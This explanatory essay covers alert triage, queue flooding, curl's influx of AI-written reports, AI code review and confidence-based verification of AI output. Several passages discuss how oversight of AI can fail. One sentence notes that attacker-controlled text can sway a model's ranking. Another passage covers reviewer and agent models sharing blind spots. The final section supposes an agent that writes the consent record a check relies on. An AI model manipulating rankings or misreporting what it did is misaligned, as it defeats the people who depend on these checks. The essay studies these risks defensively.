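A hospital shouldn't expect to deter everyone with so little auditing. Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties themselves, and the employees in their model know the auditor's policy and calculate the odds perfectly. A real employee who is curious about a neighbor may not think about audits at all. The model also treats each misuse as a single event, so it ignores the chance of catching someone who does it repeatedly.

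### Training a defender against an attacker

Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, model an attacker and a defender who both adapt over time. The attacker sees every uninspected alert, remembers past inspections and knows the defender's policy, but can't see the next random draw. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting. Both have limited budgets, and the defender catches an attack by inspecting any alert the attack raised.

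Suppose N alerts of one type are waiting, S of them come from an attack, and the defender inspects n of the N at random. The chance of missing the attack is roughly (1 − n/N)^S, so an attack that raises many alerts is easier to catch.

There are far too many possible policies to compare directly. The researchers therefore build up a short list for each side, using the *double oracle* method:

1. Each side starts with a simple policy, such as spreading its budget evenly.
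2. A program computes the best random mix of the policies that each side has so far.
3. One neural network learns to do as much damage as possible against the defender's mix. Another learns to lose as little as possible against the attacker's mix.
4. The program adds both new policies to the lists and returns to step 2, until neither side gains much from a new policy.

This usually took fewer than ten rounds. The defender ends up with several neural networks and a probability of using each one. The chosen network takes the numbers of waiting alerts as input and outputs the share of inspections each alert type gets.

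The first case study ran Suricata, a free program that raises alerts about suspicious network traffic, on recordings from a small network with ten desktop computers. The researchers multiplied the false alerts by 100, to about 92,000 every half hour, to imitate a larger company. In the main comparison, the defender could inspect about 1,000 of them.

The learned policy did 50% better, measured by the defender's loss, than *uniform inspection*, which divides the inspections equally among alert types. Uniform inspection did much better than following Suricata's fixed severity levels. The two alert types with the highest severity produced about 48,000 false alerts every half hour, so a defender with 1,000 inspections would have used them all on those two types. Four of the seven attacks in the simulation raised no alerts of either type, so an attacker could use those four without any risk.

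Uniform inspection at least covers every type of alert. One attack raised only six alerts, among about 1,600 false ones of the same type. If the defender used a seventh of the inspections, or 143, on that type, they would catch the attack about 43% of the time.

These results are good evidence against a fixed severity order. They are weaker evidence of how much a good ranking model would lose to the same attacker, because Tong and colleagues didn't test one. Their own policy also ignores differences between alerts of the same type that a ranking model could use.

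The second case study used about 285,000 credit card transactions, of which fewer than 500 were fraudulent. A fraud detector produced nearly 100 false alerts every half hour, and the defender could inspect 10 to 30 alerts. The learned policy typically did at least 25% better than the alternatives, including Yan and colleagues' method. That method sometimes did worse than uniform inspection, probably because it plans each period separately while the attacker looks further ahead.

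The method of Yan and colleagues beat the learned policy against a careless attacker, who chose the most damaging frauds and ignored the chance of getting caught. Its advantage was 8% when the defender had few inspections and 13% when the defender had more. But when the defender had more inspections, a more careful attacker could make the method's results nearly 18% worse.

Preparing for a clever attacker can therefore increase losses to a predictable one. In the small game, if an intruder used the first attack every day, the company would lose nothing under the fixed ranking and 0.75 a day under the random one. A bank with mostly opportunistic fraudsters might reasonably prefer a simpler policy, but a defense ministry probably shouldn't.

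Both sides also need estimates of what the other can do. In the network study, the learned policy did only about 5% worse when the defender misjudged the attacker's budget by half. That is reassuring, but the attackers in both studies were simulated and limited to attacks the researchers had listed.

### Flooding the queue

Random inspection becomes less useful if an attacker can add harmless items to the queue. If 100 of 10,000 daily alerts are checked at random, each has a 1% chance of inspection. If the attacker increases the number of alerts tenfold, that chance falls to 0.1%. An intruder who raises one alert a day would then have a 3% chance of facing a random check within a month, down from 26%.

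A flood of harmless alerts with low scores doesn't change the top 500, but it makes the random checks less likely to find real attacks. If the harmless alerts score high, they push real attacks out of the top 500. A team that watches only the total number of alerts could miss this second problem, since 500 extra alerts may be enough to cause it.

*Two Can Play That Game* (Shah, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) studies alert flooding in a simulated security center modeled on one that works with the US Army Research Laboratory. Analysts inspect alerts in order of arrival, so a flood delays real alerts instead of removing them. About 1,919 alerts arrive each hour, and the analysts can normally inspect 1,920. That leaves one spare inspection an hour, so a backlog of 4,350 alerts would take about six months to clear. A backlog of that size is enough to raise the average wait above four hours, which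 the center considers unacceptable.

The center can call in extra analysts for up to 28,800 additional inspections every two weeks. A reinforcement learning program decides when to use them. The researchers trained an attacker to send extra alerts at the worst possible times, and found that the result depended mainly on which side had more to spend:

- With 28,800 extra alerts, the attacker couldn't raise the average wait above three hours in any of 500 simulated runs. In 97% of hours it stayed below two.
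- With 10% more alerts, the average wait exceeded four hours in 22% of hours, even though the attacker had a daily limit.

A simple rule also worked fairly well. Whenever the backlog passed a set threshold, the center called in enough analysts to remove the excess. In the worst run, the average wait reached three to four hours, longer than under the learned policy but still acceptable. A manager can understand and check this rule much more easily than a neural network, which may justify an extra hour's wait.

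The learned policy was trained under an assumption about the size of the batches in which alerts arrive. An attacker who violated that assumption could make the policy use up its reserve too early, a weakness its designers hadn't anticipated. The average wait then exceeded four hours in 12% of hours. After the researchers added this attacker to the training, the wait stayed below two hours about 95% of the time. The retrained policy let the queue grow slightly longer before drawing on its reserve.

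A flood of alerts can also wear out the analysts. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) modeled attackers who send feints, which are alerts meant only to use up an analyst's attention. In their model, a new alert can interrupt the analyst before they finish the previous one. Their system learns when to make the next few alerts less noticeable so that the analyst can complete an inspection.

Hiding some alerts from simulated operators reduced the modeled cost of attacks by 16% to 20%. The costs, inspection times and reactions to stress were all assumptions. The idea is plausible for an operator who gets a new alert about every ten seconds. However, the system protects the quality of some inspections by leaving other alerts uninspected, and one of those may be the real attack.

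### curl's flood of bug reports

Outsiders have flooded the software project curl with reports of possible security flaws, though not as an attack. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and most phones, cars and televisions contain a copy. A team of seven decides which of the reported flaws are real. According to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's founder Daniel Stenberg, each report occupies three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours.

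In mid-2025 the curl team was receiving about two reports a week. According to daniel.haxx.se's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless machine-written text, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The team was therefore spending between 30 and 240 hours for each real vulnerability it confirmed, and some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

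The project tried banning people who sent such reports, but they could open new accounts. On February 1, 2026, it stopped paying rewards for reports. The worthless ones had nearly disappeared by spring, but the number of reports kept growing. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the volume in April at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% confirmed as vulnerabilities. By late May, the project was receiving more than one report a day. Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving, so it's hard to know how much the change helped.

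At that rate, the team would confirm about one vulnerability a week, compared with one every ten weeks in mid-2025. Rejecting every report written with AI would have lost few useful reports in 2025, but nearly all of them a year later, when almost every reporter was using AI. A team that filters a large number of reports needs to keep checking some of those it rejects, because report quality can change within months.

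The maintainers then tried a blunter defense by accepting no vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes the break as a great relief that gave them time for other work on curl. They had expected a rush of delayed reports afterwards, but only seven arrived in the first week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. One was a real vulnerability, of low severity.

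Stenberg thought the break was unlikely to have harmed curl's users, but this is unknown, because an attacker who found a flaw in July would have had little reason to announce it. Even so, a short closure that everyone knows about may be safer than having a tired team keep accepting and misjudging reports.

Since October 26, 2026, the curl project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly and to use the private channel only for more serious ones, according to daniel.haxx.se. This should help others notice duplicates, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before the project has fixed it. The reporter's estimate of severity now helps decide whether a flaw stays secret, and Stenberg says on the same site that AI tools are still bad at estimating severity. Sensibly, people who are unsure can still report privately.

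### What the defenses cost

Grouping duplicates is probably the best place to start. One attack in Tong and colleagues' data raised 1,230 alerts of the same type, which a program could show to an analyst as a single item. However, one wrong verdict would then close them all, as with DeepCASE's clusters. The team can limit this risk by grouping only alerts that come from the same source and rule within a short period, and by opening a few random alerts from each large group. It should also record the number of alerts in each group, because a sudden increase can be a sign of an attack.

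Per-source limits prevent one computer or account from filling the queue. Suppose 10,000 ordinary alerts arrive along with 90,000 from a single source, and the team can check 100 at random. Reserving 90 of those checks for the ordinary alerts raises each one's chance of inspection from 0.1% to 0.9%, but lowers the chance for each of the other 90,000 to about 0.01%. The limit therefore helps if the 90,000 alerts are a distraction from an attack elsewhere, but hurts if the attack is hidden among them. Limits also do little against someone who can keep creating new accounts, as curl found.

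Reserving some inspections for randomly chosen alerts leaves fewer for the ranked list, but random selection still works when the scores are wrong. This matters because attackers can sway a language model's ranking through text they control. The number of random checks has to grow with the number of alerts, though. If alerts increased tenfold, the team would need 1,000 random checks a day instead of 100 to keep each alert's chance of random selection at 1%.

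Calling in extra analysts during a flood of alerts is practical only if each check is quick. In the simulation by Shah and colleagues, an analyst spends about 15 seconds on an alert, so 28,800 extra inspections take 120 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 4,800 hours, or 60 more people working full time for two weeks. An attacker might need only a program that runs overnight to create that much work, but few companies could find that many trained analysts at short notice.

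## Checking AI output, and letting the model settle easy cases

A company's own programmers can overload their colleagues with code to review, much as outsiders overloaded curl's maintainers with reports. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes how this happened at Assembled, which makes customer-support software, when its programmers began using AI agents to write code. The median wait for a first human review of a change rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026. Overloaded reviewers may also read less carefully. Salesforce's *Scaling Code Reviews* reports that the company's code volume grew by about 30%, while the time people spent reviewing the largest changes leveled off or fell.

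Ranking the output can help, but letting a model settle the cases it is sure of could save more work.

### Repairing two logic datasets

Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, used models to direct the review of two datasets that test how well AI systems translate English into formal logic. Each item pairs an English text with a formula that should mean the same thing. In one faulty item, the text means that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the formula means the reverse, that every relaxing vacation includes both.

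Two researchers checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS by hand and found wrong formulas in about 42% of each. The MALLS items came from a set that its creators had described as human-checked.

The researchers then tested whether a language model could have found the errors sooner. The model reads the text and the formula and answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they match. If it answers "no" or "unsure", it also proposes a replacement formula. People review the "unsure" items first, then the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. In a second version, the model writes its own formula without using the existing one, then judges the formula it wrote.

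| Model's verdict | Resulting formula correct, first version | Resulting formula correct, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 93% | 84% |
| No | 51% | 45% |
| Unsure | 28% | 31% |

The 51% measures the replacements, so it doesn't mean that half of the rejected formulas were fine. The 93% is somewhat inflated because it averages three models on three datasets, one of which was a control set without errors, where a "yes" could not be wrong. On the two datasets with errors, the average is about 90%.

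With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three models, people would have to review only 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS to make 90% of the formulas correct. If they reviewed the original datasets in random order, they would have to review 76% of each. Some of the reduction comes from Gemma's rewriting of the formulas rather than its ranking. If Gemma wrote all the formulas from scratch and people reviewed them in random order, they would have to review 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS. With GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, they would have to review about 46% and 37%, even using its best instructions for ranking and correcting.

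These figures assume a reviewer who never makes mistakes. For 9% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items, the two researchers initially disagreed about whether the original formula was correct.

The model also does more than rank items, because it decides the formula for every item that people don't review. If people stop after a fifth of FOLIO, the other 220 items keep whatever formula the model approved or wrote, and about one in eight of those would be wrong. On the error-free control set, the model replaced up to 5% of the formulas with wrong ones. Curators could prevent this by keeping each original formula until a person approves the new one, but they would then have to review many more items to reach 90%.

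### Code review at OpenAI

At OpenAI, a model reviews every proposed change to the company's internal code and comments on possible faults. The programmer then decides what to do about each comment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, measure the value of a comment as:

p × saving − cost of checking − (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the chance that the comment is right. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of harm by making programmers trust the tool less. If catching a serious bug saves three hours, a comment is worth making when p is above about 15%. If catching a small fault saves only 20 minutes, p has to be above 86%.

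OpenAI deliberately accepted more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy tool. Programmers seem to like the result, since they change their code after 52.7% of comments and over 80% of reactions to comments are positive. The comments that don't lead to changes aren't all wrong. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) described several comments that had seemed mistaken until an hour of investigation showed that the model was right.

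These figures don't measure the faults the model misses. The model makes no comment on 64% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and a programmer may take that as approval. Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on the review as proof that code was safe, and warned that they could lose their skepticism. The written account calls over-reliance "a serious risk", though it also reports that fewer changes now need a bug fix later.

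The coding agent and its reviewer use the same underlying model, so they could have the same blind spots. Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on the agent's code, compared with 53% for code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. But they measured how many faults it catches using only faults that an earlier model had flagged and people had confirmed, so their test can't reveal faults that both models missed. To find those, OpenAI could have engineers closely read a random sample of the changes that received no comments.

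### Letting models approve changes

Assembled let models approve low-risk changes without a person. Two models from different companies review each change separately. An agent running on one of those models then combines the reviews and applies Assembled's policy. The policy includes fixed rules, such as a limit of 1,000 changed lines, and conditions that need judgment. Changes to billing or user permissions always go to a person.

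Models approved 43% of merged changes in the three weeks after the full launch, and a typical review took eight minutes. The number of merged changes rose to 2.4 times its level before the company adopted coding agents. The number of changes over 600 lines rose to 3.5 times its earlier level, although most of them still needed human approval. Wang attributes this to reviewers being able to concentrate on large changes because they no longer had so many small ones to read. If that is right, letting a model settle easy cases can improve human review of the hard ones.

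The share of changes that programmers later had to undo stayed at 0.8%, which is encouraging, but three weeks is too short for many bugs to appear. Engineers also began to write their changes to suit the policy, adding better descriptions and test evidence and splitting large changes into smaller parts that were more likely to qualify. This is mostly good practice, but a fault that depends on several parts may be hard to see when models approve each part separately.

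### When a check is worth its cost

*Two-threshold policies* give a general rule for choosing which cases to settle automatically. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system in which a check that uses few resources gives each AI answer a score, w, between 0 and 1. A "strong" check, such as review by a person or a deterministic verifier, uses more resources but can settle whether the answer is correct. The system can accept the answer, reject it, or run the strong check.

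Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that w is the chance that the answer is correct. A strong check costs $1, accepting a wrong answer costs $20, and rejecting a correct one costs $5. The expected costs are then:

- strong check: $1
- accept: $20 × (1 − w)
- reject: $5 × w

Accepting gives the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.95, rejecting does when w is below 0.2, and anything in between should go to the strong check. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, if the scores are calibrated, no other policy that uses only the score can have a lower expected loss. When mistakes do little harm compared with the burden of checking, the middle region disappears and the system should never use the strong check.

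Under the same rule, the model could close few security alerts. If a ten-minute inspection costs $20 and a missed attack costs $100,000, the model should close an alert only when the chance of an attack is below 1 in 5,000. The average alert in the earlier example has a 1 in 500 chance. To be 95% confident that a group of alerts is safe enough to close, the team would need to check about 15,000 of them at random and find no attacks. The policy is better suited to work where mistakes cost little and happen often enough to measure.

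To be useful, scores have to be calibrated and also *sharp*, meaning that many of them are close to 0 or 1. If 70% of answers are correct, a model that gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the system would have to send every answer to the strong check.

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) consider a team that can review only a fixed number of items. If the scores are calibrated and the goal is to get as many items right as possible, people should review the items with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is most likely to be wrong. This order differs from that of a ranked queue, which starts with the highest scores. The difference hardly matters for security alerts, since few would have a calibrated score above 0.5. It matters more for AI output with many errors, because a two-threshold policy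 rejects the worst answers without human review.

Muric and Minton applied their method to a real system that matches records about the same person or company. They estimate that it could reach an F1 score above 0.985 with people reviewing fewer than 3% of the pairs. But they had no correct answers to check this against, so the estimate assumes that the scores are calibrated and the reviewers make no mistakes. A team would have to test both assumptions before relying on the estimate.

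### Adjusting the thresholds with random checks

Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, that doesn't need calibrated scores. The user sets a target, α, for the share of incorrect answers the system accepts without a strong check. Another target limits the share of correct answers it rejects.

The algorithm always runs the strong check on scores between the two thresholds. It also checks a random share, q, of the answers outside them, because otherwise it would get no evidence about its mistakes there. When a strong check finds an incorrect answer, the algorithm adjusts the threshold for acceptance:

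- If the answer scored above the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − α)/q.
- If it scored below, the threshold falls by ηα/q, with q equal to 1 in the middle region.

The step size, η, sets how quickly the threshold moves. With α = 5%, η = 0.01 and random checks on 10% of accepted answers, an incorrect answer found above the threshold raises it by 0.095, and one in the middle region lowers it by 0.0005. These movements balance when 5% of incorrect answers score above the threshold. Dividing by q compensates for the mistakes that the random checks miss, just as it does when a team estimates missed attacks.

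One experiment used four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, another language model scored each move, and the strong check was a program that compared the move with the solution.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Selective, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Selective, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
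| Selective, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, the system needed 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The first two checks per puzzle raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points, while the next three or so added only 2.1.

The savings were smaller on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. Checking every answer gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 strong checks per problem, and the selective policy gave 60% with two. The scores were also less sharp on these problems, with an average distance from 0.5 of 0.36, compared with 0.47 on easy problems (the maximum possible is 0.5). In both experiments, the strong check could use the correct answer, which a human reviewer usually doesn't have.

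### What the guarantee covers

The algorithm's guarantee holds for any sequence of questions and any scoring model, though a bad model will need more strong checks. But the guarantee limits only the average error rate. If a tenth of the incorrect answers were about geometry and the rest about algebra, a system with a 5% target could accept 32% of the incorrect geometry answers and 2% of the incorrect algebra answers. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could set thresholds by context.

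A 5% target also doesn't mean that 95% of accepted answers are correct, though a user might read it that way. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are incorrect. The system can accept 45 of them, or 5%, and still meet its target. Even if it also accepted all 100 correct answers, 45 of the 145 accepted answers, nearly a third, would be wrong.

The guarantee is also weak until the system has processed many incorrect answers. With a 5% target, random checks on 10% of answers and a step size of 0.05, the theorem gives 95% confidence that the wrong-acceptance rate is below about 40% after 1,000 incorrect answers, and below about 8% after 100,000. The algorithm did much better in the experiments, accepting between 4.7% and 5.3% of incorrect answers on MATH with 5% targets. But a security team relying on the theorem would have to count attacks in place of incorrect answers, since attacks are the cases it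 must not accept as harmless. At 20 attacks a day, it would take nearly 14 years to reach 100,000.

### Company filings without a certificate

*VERA-8B* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a model that looks for signs of audit risk, such as weak financial controls, in companies' filings with US regulators. The system settles a filing as positive only if the model is confident and quotes supporting text that passes a fixed-rule check. It also settles confident negatives, and sends all other filings to a person.

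On 310 test filings, the system settled 258 (83.2%) automatically, 76 as positive and 182 as negative, and left 52 for review. The reported error rate among the 258 was 1.94%, or five filings. All 182 negatives were correct, so the five errors were apparently among the positives, which would make about 7% of those wrong. Every automatic positive had a quotation that passed the check, so a finding can evidently be wrong even when its supporting text is real.

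The perfect result on negatives also depends on the definition of a correct answer. Liu and Chen label a filing positive only if it contains evidence that their rulebook accepts. A filing whose only risks fall outside the rulebook is therefore labeled negative, even if regulators later took action against the company. This is reasonable for a system that must cite evidence, but the 182 correct negatives don't show that the companies are sound.

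Liu and Chen also required a statistical bound on wrongly settled cases before they would certify the system for use. The system didn't meet this requirement, so they issued no certificate. They had set aside only 99 filings for calibration, and even if the system had made no errors on those, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. The failure doesn't show that the system is bad, but a firm that insisted on the certificate would still have to review all 310 filings.

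### How much people still have to read

*The Checking Problem* measures the remaining work more directly. It covers about 5,100 scored pieces of output from four models, across six office tasks and three ways of instructing the models. A reviewer reads the output with the lowest stated confidence first and stops at a threshold. The study sets that threshold on half the cases and tests it on the other half, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1% of the output.

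| Instructions to the model | Share a person must review | Set-ups that met the 1% limit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Also cite sources and state confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| Then check and correct the answers | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

Asking the model for sources and confidence halves how much the reviewer has to read and adds only two seconds. The comparison is generous to this approach, though, because without stated confidence the reviewer has no way to choose what to read. A separate ranking model might have provided a way to choose.

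Both approaches broke the error limit in some set-ups, although the paper describes self-checking as the only one that does. The approach without self-checking broke it in three of 20 set-ups, so a manager couldn't safely assume that either would keep errors below 1%. The confidence scores contained little information. Their AUROC averaged about 0.64, compared with 0.5 for a random order, and was only 0.52 for summaries of real company filings.

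The paper also warns that choosing the threshold with hindsight understates how much people must read by a factor of about 2.7. That figure fits the results for plain instructions, where hindsight would cut the share to be read from 100% to 38%. For models that stated their confidence, it would cut the share only from 49% to 40%. The general warning is still sound, because a team has to choose its threshold before it knows where the errors are.

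It may be safer to automate the whole of an easy task than to trust a model's confidence scores on a difficult one. Every model tested extracted standard fields from fund documents without an error, while average accuracy on reconciling accounts was 80%. The fund documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so a company would need to test a model on its own documents before it stopped checking the output.

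The study's answer key also had a wrong entry. Two models lost marks for correct answers, and another appeared perfect because it made the same mistake. All the automatic checks passed, and the author found the error only because the result looked implausible.

### Which rules can code settle?

Before a system can use a deterministic verifier, someone has to decide which questions the verifier can answer. Suppose a broker must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgment. If a model wrongly assigns that question to the program too, the program may approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nobody will review the result.

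Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can distinguish conditions that a fixed procedure can check from those that need judgment. Four models labeled 832 conditions from regulations and other sets of rules. They agreed almost perfectly on obvious cases but often disagreed on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. GPT-4o labeled 41 of these 231 as checkable, while Llama 3.1 labeled 145.

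Because another model had supplied the reference labels for the regulations, Rhodes also had a person label 54 whole FINRA rules as checkable or not. Rhodes excluded one rule and compared the models' labels with the person's on the other 53, of which 20 were checkable. The models disagreed with each other on 34% of the rules. They missed between 45% and 85% of the checkable rules, but wrongly called only 3% to 18% of the others checkable. Most of these mistakes would waste a reviewer's time rather than let a violation through. The test is small and relies on one person's judgment, but it supports the finding that models disagree about which rules are checkable.

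The models often made the more dangerous mistake on 73 conditions from the rules of a working credit agent. Depending on the model, they labeled 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgment as checkable. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. Having a program read the consent field in the records looks like an easy check, but it would only confirm the agent's own account, because the agent fills in that field.

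Asking several models helps less when they make the same mistake. All four models called 41 of the 73 conditions checkable by a program, but seven of those needed judgment. Rhodes also tried writing a program for each condition and testing whether it agreed with a model acting as judge. This showed whether the program could reproduce the judge's answers, but little about whether the condition was suitable for a program, because the program and the judge could make the same mistake.

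Rhodes's alternative tests how the program behaves. The program may read only fields that the agent can't write, and its verdict must change when relevant facts change but not when someone rewords the record. This test approved 20 conditions, three of them wrongly. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 17% for unanimous agreement, which approved twice as many conditions. The test is a useful safeguard, but it is not yet reliable enough to use on its own.

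People could decide once whether a condition needs judgment and then reuse the answer, although Rhodes argues that people can't make these decisions because they recur with every action an agent takes. The answer normally depends on the condition's wording, not on the particular action. At five minutes each, 2,000 conditions would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work. After that, people would only need to sort new and amended rules and recheck old ones when the available records change.
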